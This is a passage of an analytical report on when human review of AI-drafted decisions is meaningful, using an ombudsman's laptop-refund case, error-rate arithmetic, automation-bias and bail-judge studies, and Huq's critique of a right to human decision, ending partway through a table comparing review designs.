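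The draft assessment, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), shows how much the number of decisions classed as automated depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, although many more use AI. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. In a government survey of organisations that had adopted AI, 84 per cent said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. But these are the organisations' own descriptions, and Uber also described its account closures as human decisions.

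### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have asked when people control what a machine does. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons and self-driving cars. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has taken on as their own.

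The condition they call tracking requires the people and machines, as one system, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the facts change so that those humans have good reason to want another result, the result should change too. Suppose the laptop's manufacturer announces that the charging ports on this model corrode without any contact with liquid, which is a strong reason to accept the consumer's claim. If the trader's system keeps refusing such claims, it fails the tracking condition, even if an employee approves every refusal.

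Tracing requires the outcome to be linked to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An employee who approves refusals without knowing that the software cannot read repair reports does not meet this condition, but the manager who chose the software might.

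An automated system with no reviewer could in principle satisfy both of these conditions, if its designers understood it and it responded to the right reasons, but the ICO would still treat its decisions as solely automated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are concerned with control over a system, whereas the ICO wants a person involved in each decision. A claimant has reason to want both, because even a well-designed system can misread a photograph.

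Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons the system should respond to, which is especially difficult in disputes. A refund system could respond perfectly to the trader's reasons for saving money and still treat consumers unfairly. An ombudsman's system would have to respond to consumer law and the evidence, even when the result suits neither party.

### Whether precise wording is enough

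Wilson and colleagues would say that an organisation can avoid all these distinctions simply by advertising "a human in the loop". This is partly because "loop" has two meanings. Someone whose colleague keeps them in the loop receives information but usually isn't expected to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, the operator receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. A company can give its staff only information and let customers assume that the staff have control. Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to do this, since merely mentioning a human may take a system outside rules that apply only when decisions are solely automated.

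One could reply that vague wording can be repaired. Baum and Laux's test already separates an employee who must approve a refusal from one who can only stop it. Wilson and colleagues themselves say a careful account should specify who takes part and when, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. The ombudsman's office could replace "a human is in the loop" with "a caseworker reads both parties' evidence and can change the draft before we send it". The consumer could challenge that statement if it were untrue.

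This fixes most of the problem but not the last item on the list. An organisation can describe a person's role accurately without showing that the person makes any difference. Showing this requires evidence of how often reviewers find errors, which researchers have measured in other settings. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking for such evidence whenever someone cites a human in the loop, and this seems right even when an organisation describes the role in full.

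### Four caseworkers and one draft

Suppose the ombudsman's AI system drafts a recommendation to reject the €600 claim because the repair shop found residue in the charging port. The shop also wrote in its report that the residue could have come from a cleaning product used at the factory, but the draft omits this. The outcome may depend on how the caseworker reviews the recommendation.

A caseworker who clicks "approve" after ten seconds is in the loop, but has no time to read the repair report, let alone compare it with the draft. Ten seconds might be enough to confirm that a form has a signature, but not to settle a disputed fact. The caseworker has authority on paper and acts early enough, yet the sentence about the cleaning product cannot affect the result. After the Uber ruling, the office could not make this review count as meaningful by producing a manual that tells caseworkers to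 study the file.

Giving the caseworker an hour would not help if they could see only the AI system's summary. "The repair shop found residue in the port" is true, and a conscientious person could reject the claim because of it. The review fails because the caseworker has no access to the evidence. Judges and managers also rely on summaries that other people write, but they can usually open the file. The office could make the caseworker's involvement meaningful in a similar way by showing the summary to both parties and letting the caseworker check anything the parties dispute.

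A caseworker who sees the draft and then reads the whole file can find the missing sentence. This probably satisfies the ICO's criteria if the caseworker is competent and free to disagree. In the ICO's example of decision support, the human resources manager also starts from an automated flag. Automation bias is still a risk, because a caseworker who has read that liquid caused the fault may look for confirmation and skim past the cleaning product. The office should therefore record how often caseworkers depart from the draft and why. If they had approved thousands of drafts without changing any, it would be fair to ask, as in SCHUFA, whether the draft was in effect the decision.

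A caseworker's involvement is most clearly meaningful when they read the file and record a provisional decision before opening the AI system's draft. The draft cannot influence that first reading, but it can still reveal something the caseworker missed. The office saves little time, because the caseworker does the whole job before seeing the draft. The benefit also disappears if managers expect caseworkers to adopt the draft whenever it conflicts with their own decision, or demand written reasons only from those who don't. Even then, an auditor can use the provisional decisions to check how often caseworkers changed their decisions to match the draft, and whether they were right to.

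## Whether human reviewers correct AI errors

A caseworker who has read the whole file and has full authority to reject an AI system's draft can still approve a wrong draft or introduce errors into a correct one. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that review improves results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they mentioned research on how people use algorithms, it was usually to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

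Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies cause harm of their own, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who oversees it, then blame that human when the algorithm fails. The claim that oversight gives false reassurance depends on the evidence about reviewers, since an agency would be right to feel reassured if they caught most mistakes and made few new ones.

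### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an ombudsman's office receives 10,000 complaints a year and its AI system drafts a recommendation for each. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that caseworkers correct, and *w* the share of correct drafts that they wrongly change. After review, the share of wrong recommendations is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The left-hand term represents the errors that caseworkers miss, and the right-hand term represents the errors that they introduce. If *e* is 5 per cent, *c* is 40 per cent and *w* is 2 per cent (hypothetical values), the system produces 500 wrong drafts out of 10,000, and caseworkers correct 200 of them. But they also introduce errors into 190 of the 9,500 correct drafts, so the 10,000 reviews reduce the number of wrong recommendations by only ten, from 500 to 490.

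Review reduces the number of errors only if *ce* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, caseworkers have to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong draft as a correct one. In the example they are 20 times as likely, so their review only slightly reduces the number of errors. A particular group of reviewers is useful only when the error rate *e* is above *w*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 4.8 per cent for these caseworkers.

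The same caseworkers would do very different things for a worse system and a better one:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

Human review more than doubles the number of errors with the best of these systems. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore have to become more discerning to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

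The total also obscures the harm to individual parties. At a 5 per cent error rate, the review helps 200 parties but causes 190 others to lose cases that the draft had decided correctly. The caseworkers change 390 drafts, which looks like diligent oversight, but only just over half of the changes are right. Counting how often staff overrule the system can reveal that they are approving drafts without proper scrutiny, but not whether their changes are correct.

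For simplicity, the formula treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that a caseworker who changes a wrong draft makes it right. It also holds *c* and *w* fixed, although research on automation suggests that *c* falls when the system is good.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to the literature summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, such as a draft that wrongly blames liquid damage. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem that the system did not flag, such as a missing page in the report.

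Whether reviewers correct AI errors depends largely on attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They found that people were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot else to think about. A caseworker with a long queue is in that position most of the day.

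The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens also make correction more work, because reviewers can accept a draft with one click but must write a new one if they reject it.

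Specialists are also susceptible to automation bias. Bauer cites a 2023 crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't measure how often automation bias caused errors across all the scans, or how many other errors the AI system prevented.

Motivation does not solve the problem either. Experiments on vigilance showed decades ago that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write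 down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can presumably also tick a box marked "I have reviewed the evidence" without paying attention to the evidence.

Lack of practice weakens knowledge as well as manual skill, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An ombudsman's office could face the same problem. Caseworkers who spent ten years deciding complaints themselves may recognise a bad AI draft, but their successors will have learned the job by approving drafts. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and caseworkers could similarly decide some complaints without a draft.

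Bainbridge also pointed out a contradiction in the operator's job. An organisation installs a machine because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is odd to rely on it to check them. This objection has less force when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks.

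Reviewers can also become less accurate when the AI system improves. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI system becomes more accurate. In an experiment to test this, 181 professional recruiters assessed nearly 8,000 résumés with recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm judged applicants less accurately than those with a poorer one, so in the formula *c* fell along with *e*.

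Fear of blame can have the same effect. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges had less to fear from a mistake when they could share the blame with the algorithm. A caseworker can likewise share the blame for approving a bad draft, but not for rejecting a good one.

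*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on the type of task they do at work, and the studies that did find bias in similar conditions found much less of it. Laboratory results with paid volunteers may therefore overstate how readily a trained caseworker would follow a bad draft, but they provide little evidence about how a trained caseworker would act after a year of approving good drafts.

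### Why reviewers change correct outputs

People also reject machines that work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. This tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, raises *w*.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on discrimination in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both tendencies. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany, who would serve as the "applicants", do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained two types of model to predict how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly,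 Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if they chose well. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair model's recommendations and 477 to see the generic model's. They told the last two groups which type of model they had, and warned the generic-model group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

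The warning made no measurable difference, as participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and German applicants. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic model, participants favoured men instead, and discrimination against Italians also appeared.

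Yet the participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, but those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, with participants overriding the fair model in favour of the kinds of people they already preferred.

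This last claim needs qualifying, because people's own preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none. The models changed the average result but not this personal bias. The stakes were also only a few euros, and the applicants were strangers adding up numbers. Even so, the experiment shows that a person can distrust a system too much to benefit from its accuracy and still be influenced by its bias.

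In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people were more willing to go along with a biased system. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without help and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices came to mirror the bias. The two experiments differ in who took part, how they saw the advice and what they stood to gain, so neither gives a general rate at which people follow AI.

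In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real decisions by judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The paper reports that the other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, with decisions that were both more accurate and fairer.

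Public scrutiny changed how often judges followed an algorithm's recommendations but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined judges who faced re-election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

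### Trials with real judges

The most direct way to measure the effect of an AI recommendation is to give it to judges in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a written promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, predicts whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns these predictions into a recommendation.

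Errors are difficult to count in such cases because, if a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after an unconditional release. Randomisation still makes it possible to compare judges' errors with and without the score, because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released unconditionally. If fewer of these people are among those released in one group, more of them must be among those who had to post bail in that group.

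The interim data covered 1,891 cases. Judges departed from the score's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when they did not see the score and about 25 per cent when they did. They were no more accurate with the score, and they did not reliably override it in the right cases. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient to women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

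The comparison more relevant to human oversight is between a judge who sees the score and the score alone. In Dane County, judges who saw the score did better, because following it automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got a similar result when they asked Llama3, a 2024 language model, to decide the cases from the same inputs. Llama3 is far weaker than current models, so the finding about the score is more likely to hold up.

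This result may be consistent with the finding that nine in ten judges override an algorithm badly, although the two seem to conflict. The studies cover different places, tools and methods, and may have different values of *e* in the formula. A judge of ordinary ability can improve a poor tool's results but worsen a good one's.

A second trial shows how much results depend on the local judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges used the same assessment but decided from written documents, without a hearing. The tool's recommendations were more lenient than these judges' decisions, whereas in Wisconsin they had been harsher. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without its advice, judges required cash bail when the tool would have recommended release. When judges saw the advice, the share was 46.1 per cent.

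Whether this was an improvement depends on how the harms are weighted. Imai and colleagues calculated results for many weights. The more harm they assigned to cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the tool scored better. With other weights the answer was unclear. Complaint bodies face a similar problem. If an office considers wrongly refusing a refund worse than wrongly granting one, it can't judge its caseworkers by just counting their errors, and traders may dispute its weights.

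### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It measured the differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations and so lets researchers combine results from different scales.

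People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues highlight another finding, that combinations gained in creative tasks but lost in decision tasks, a category that includes reviewing complaints.

Most of those experiments used older types of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis automatically. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyze 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers and find almost the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

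An office that now decides every complaint by hand could therefore expect AI assistance to help on average, but an office whose system already outperforms its staff has less reason to expect that adding staff review will help. Citing only one of these comparisons can make human involvement look like a clear success or a clear failure.

The results vary widely around the averages, and about 93 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between experiments, not chance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI system by itself, and these experiments may not be typical. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its system is better. The agents that collected the data may have made mistakes, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. None of these caveats is evidence that two checks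 are always better than one.

### What might make reviewers better

Defenders of human review can reply that these studies mostly test badly designed review, where a person sees a finished answer and has little time, information or reason to question it. The evidence is stronger for some proposed improvements than for others.

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people judging AI output, stresses how hard it is to give people useful help once they have seen the output of a system that is usually right. However, deciding first mainly addresses missed errors. A caseworker who has committed to a view may defend it even when the system's draft is correct. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which computer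 assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Another reply is that reviewers know things the system does not. Bail research by Angelova and colleagues offers suggestive evidence that the successful minority of judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and overreacted less to striking facts. But reviewers who believe they have such insight do not necessarily decide better. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals said they were better than AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, yet their choices in the experiment had earned them less than the recommendations would have. A caseworker who can telephone the repair shop has a real advantage over the system, but one who reads the same documents and relies on a feeling about the consumer may not.

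Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases could also help. Suppose the ombudsman's system marks 1,000 of its 10,000 drafts as uncertain, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. If the same caseworkers review only the marked drafts, they correct 120 errors and introduce 14, leaving 394, compared with 490 when they review everything. Fewer errors remain because the other 9,000 drafts have an error rate of about 2.2 per cent, well below the rate needed for these caseworkers to correct more errors than they introduce.

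That calculation is again illustrative, and it assumes that the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The 200 errors among the unmarked drafts would reach the parties unchecked. Evidence from practice is thin. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated when judges in Dane County should see the risk score, and found that it was worth showing only for defendants with many risk factors. Showing it in those cases lowered the estimated rate of wrong decisions by only one percentage point compared with never showing it. This is at best indirect evidence, because the study examined which cases should get algorithmic advice, not which should get human review.

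Humans and AI can also divide a task, instead of having the human check the AI's work. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where humans and AI handled different parts of a task. At the ombudsman's office, software might work out whether the legal guarantee still applied, while a caseworker decided what had damaged the charging port. The finding is a correlation, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

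Explanations have a mixed record. The same analysis links them to larger gains over humans working alone, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they increased over-reliance. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out from scratch. A link to the sentence in the repair report that mentions residue in the port would probably help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph on why the claim should fail.

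Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre study complained about this, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether this feedback works. The large differences between bail judges suggest that an office could also use such data to reserve the power to override for caseworkers whose past overrides were mostly correct.

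Green would require government agencies to produce evidence of this kind before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. An agency that could not show this could not use human oversight to justify the algorithm. The agency would also have to publish its reasons and obtain democratic approval.

An ombudsman's office can collect much of the evidence more easily than a bail court, because it can reopen a file. It could take a random sample of cases, including those where the caseworker changed nothing, and have an experienced colleague decide them without seeing the draft or the result. Comparing the answers would give rough estimates of *e*, *c* and *w*. The colleague will sometimes be wrong too, and some facts, such as what happened to a laptop, may be impossible to find out. Planting false drafts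 to see who notices would be quicker, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators then stop trusting it.

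## Which decisions suit human review

A caseworker who misses every wrong draft can still be useful, for example by explaining the result to a consumer who does not understand it. Whether a decision needs a human therefore depends on the human's role and on how many errors reviewers correct.

### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind for the human in the loop:

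- correcting the system's errors, adapting its output to unusual circumstances or counteracting its bias;
- taking over or stopping the system when it fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot malfunctions;
- giving reasons for the decision;
- protecting the dignity of the people whom it affects;
- bearing responsibility for the outcome;
- showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
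- slowing the process down;
- keeping a job that software might otherwise take over;
- helping people use the system, for instance by entering their details or explaining its jargon.

One person often fills several of these roles, but the roles require different powers. A caseworker who corrects errors needs the power to change the result. One who gives reasons must understand how the system reached the result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there to absorb blame, whom the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", only has to be present.

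A naval accident shows how blame can fall on the nearest human. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it, and displayed the change in type so small that nobody noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

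Crootof and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop should state that person's role, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the rule works. An ombudsman's office should count errors if its caseworkers are there to correct them, or find out whether the parties understand the outcome if the caseworkers are there to give reasons. A regulator that wants to slow down high-frequency trading could require a person to approve each trade, and would then have no reason to want faster approvals.

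Specifying the human reviewer's role also makes it harder to disguise one purpose as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs can argue that its members must check the software for errors, but if accuracy were the only goal, better software might achieve it without them. Arbitrators and mediators who call for human control also have an interest in protecting their jobs. They may still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask what they would contribute.

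### Seven features of a decision

Kandikatla and Radeljić base the form of oversight on risk, putting a person in the loop for medium-risk and high-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones. But a reviewer may contribute nothing to a risky decision and a lot to a minor one, so it helps to consider several features of a decision separately.

Severity is the harm that a wrong decision causes. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, distinguishes mistakes that lead to a wasted trip from mistakes that deprive someone of aid. The system may rank households and queue them for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". High severity is a reason to organise review carefully, because it increases both the benefit of a good reviewer and the harm a bad one can do, but it does not show that review will help.

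How reversible a decision is depends on how much a later correction can restore. A council that cancels a wrong parking fine can refund it in full. A benefits agency can pay a claimant the arrears, but this does not bring back a home the claimant lost in the meantime.

Volume and speed determine how much attention each case can get. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review every draft, but the aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is probably too short to read a hearing transcript. The plan also made it harder to disagree with a draft than to agree. A referee who agreed only had to sign it, while one who disagreed had to revise it, and the state would investigate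 the discrepancy. Kandikatla and Radeljić add that in emergencies even a short review can cause a harmful delay.

Some decisions apply a fixed rule and others involve discretion. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour specifies in advance which facts matter, whereas an instruction to "drive reasonably" requires someone to decide which facts matter and weigh them. Huq argues that human review adds little to a fixed rule, because the driver's reasons for speeding are irrelevant. A fixed rule does narrow what the reviewer should consider, but the facts may still be wrong, for example if a speed camera misread the number plate.

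Reviewers also do better when they can check an answer. Anyone can compare a number plate with a photograph, and digging up a water pipe shows whether it is defective. Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding bad pipes. The people who then made the choices instead found bad pipes far less often. A bail judge cannot check a prediction that someone will commit a crime in this way.

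A person may have information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate.

The affected person may have the missing information, but can use it only if they can contest the decision. To do that, they must find out about it, understand the grounds and reach someone who can change it. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent them automatic questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check. If they did not reply, the agency began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had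 reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped. When people are unlikely to contest a decision in time, the safeguard has to come before the decision takes effect.

### Huq's case against a general right

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights that governments have endorsed: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decision-making, and to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, and objects mainly to human review after a machine has decided.

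One possible reason for the right is accuracy, but where either a machine or an official could do the task, Huq expects the machine to make fewer mistakes in many cases and a human reviewer to add new ones. In Huq's example, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a very simple algorithm on paper, advisory instead of binding in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Huq acknowledges that this does not prove the sentences became less accurate, but studies of probation officers who overrode risk scores did find a loss of accuracy. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for procedural steps that do more harm than good.

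Another reason is that people know their own circumstances. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check mistakenly flagged her. No one found the error until a conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to appeal would also attract "Elizabeth Taylors", applicants whom the machine was right to refuse, and that reviewers cannot easily tell the two groups apart. Whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth, knowledge or social class than on the merits of their case. An agency could limit appeals to people who narrowly missed the threshold, but some of them would be Elizabeths too. If the system overlooked a relevant fact about Catherine, Huq thinks the agency should improve its data for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

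Some people defend a right to a human decision by arguing that the state owes everyone an individual, reasoned decision, or that automation gives large institutions too much power. Huq doubts that human decisions are much more transparent than machine ones, or that scattered individuals can reduce an institution's power by appealing. Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning a decision from a system that has sound training data and meets the usual standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

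Huq's argument excludes decisions for which there is too little historical data and decisions with an ethical element, which include many of the questions that courts settle. Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that predict outcomes from past cases, and thought them unsuited to questions of cause, such as what damaged a laptop. Language models can now at least draft a reasoned answer to such a question, so this technical limit has weakened, but the ethical limit remains.

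A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, replies to Huq that cost-benefit analyses of procedures have often ignored their effect on claimants' dignity. It argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what prison or the loss of benefits is like. Huq had already pointed out that a hurried hearing before a hostile official can be humiliating, and that some people might prefer a machine that does not judge them. That answers a general claim that hearings protect dignity, but not the objection of a claimant who would get a good hearing.

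A more damaging reply is that Huq's solution works only if somebody discovers that the machine is badly calibrated, and the people it misjudges are often best placed to do so. An auditor who compares decisions with an agency's records can miss errors in the records themselves, while the person described in them may spot those errors at once. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors for this reason, though people often lack the information to bring them. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose such problems. The reply therefore supports letting people contest decisions, and requiring the agency to act on what it learns, more than having a human approve every case.

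In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. The paper proposes more human involvement as the remedy, but before, after and above the loop.

### Four ways to organise review

Suppose again that an ombudsman's system handles 10,000 complaints a year and gets 500 of them wrong. The office could have a person approve every case in advance, refer only doubtful cases to a person, review a case when a party asks, or audit a sample.

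Prior approval is the only one of these that gives a human the chance to prevent harm in every case, but it also takes the most staff time. At Nevada's five minutes per case, 10,000 approvals take about 833 hours. At the original three hours per case, they take 30,000 hours. An office without enough staff for the longer reviews will be tempted to have reviewers sign off on cases without reading them properly.

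Referral lets reviewers spend the same effort on fewer cases. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a clinical trial in which a system processes most reports of minor side effects by itself and refers those it cannot interpret to a human. But a system that has learned to treat any residue in a charging port as liquid damage may be most confident when it is wrong, and if it refers only the cases it is unsure about, a caseworker will never see those files. An office can instead refer cases by outcome, as *AllotNet* does when it sends every possible rejection to a human.

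Review on request, which EU lawmakers have chosen for consumer disputes, leaves it to the parties to find the errors. If 10 per cent of the 500 people with wrong outcomes ask for a review, the office reviews 50 of these cases. If reviewers correct 80 per cent of them, they repair 40 and leave 460:

500 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 40

These percentages are hypothetical, but they show that the weakness is how few people ask for review. Perfect reviewers would correct only 50 cases, because the other 450 people never ask. If twice as many people asked, the same imperfect reviewers would correct 80. An office using this design should therefore put at least as much effort into clear notices and simple forms as into training its reviewers.

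The result also assumes that reviewers introduce no errors. If 300 people with correct outcomes also request review, and reviewers wrongly change 5 per cent of those outcomes, they create 15 new errors, leaving 475 in total. However, people who request review can tell the reviewer where to look. A comment such as "The shop says the residue could be cleaning fluid" is much more useful than a file with no comment, which is a good reason to expect a higher correction rate than in routine approval.

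The overall share of people who ask for review can hide inequality between groups. Suppose 250 of the 500 people have legal help or spare time and 16 per cent of them ask, while only 4 per cent of the other 250 do. The overall share is still 10 per cent, but reviewers correct 32 cases in the first group and eight in the second.

An audit can find errors in the cases of people who would never have asked for a review. If the office checks 500 random cases, it should find about 25 errors. Correcting them helps only those 25 people, fewer than review on request does. But if 15 of the 25 errors have the same cause, such as the system's failure to read the second page of repair reports, that cause probably accounts for about 300 errors in the whole year. The office could fix the system and reopen the affected files.

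People who review individual cases may not notice such a pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment system that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately than others' and evaluates everyone from the transcripts. Someone reviewing a single application can ignore the evaluation and assess that applicant independently. Someone who oversees the whole system can see that it fails a particular group and switch the evaluation off. Auditors who lack that power, or who have no duty to reopen old cases, can report the problem but won't change the outcomes for the 500 people.

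### Applying the criteria

Most of the decisions below need a combination of these designs. The entries describe typical cases, and a larger sum or a claimant in worse circumstances could change which designs are suitable.

| Decision | Harm from an error | Volume and speed | Rule or discretion, and can a reviewer check the answer? | What the affected person can add | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
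| Parking fine | Usually small and refundable | High volume, little urgency | Mostly a fixed rule; a photograph often settles the facts | A broken meter or the sale of the car; easy to contest if the notice arrives | Review on request, with audits |
| Credit refusal | Sometimes serious; a later loan may come too late | High volume, quick answers expected | Some discretion; nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid | Mistakes in the credit file; hard to contest without reasons | Referral of doubtful refusals, review on request and audits |
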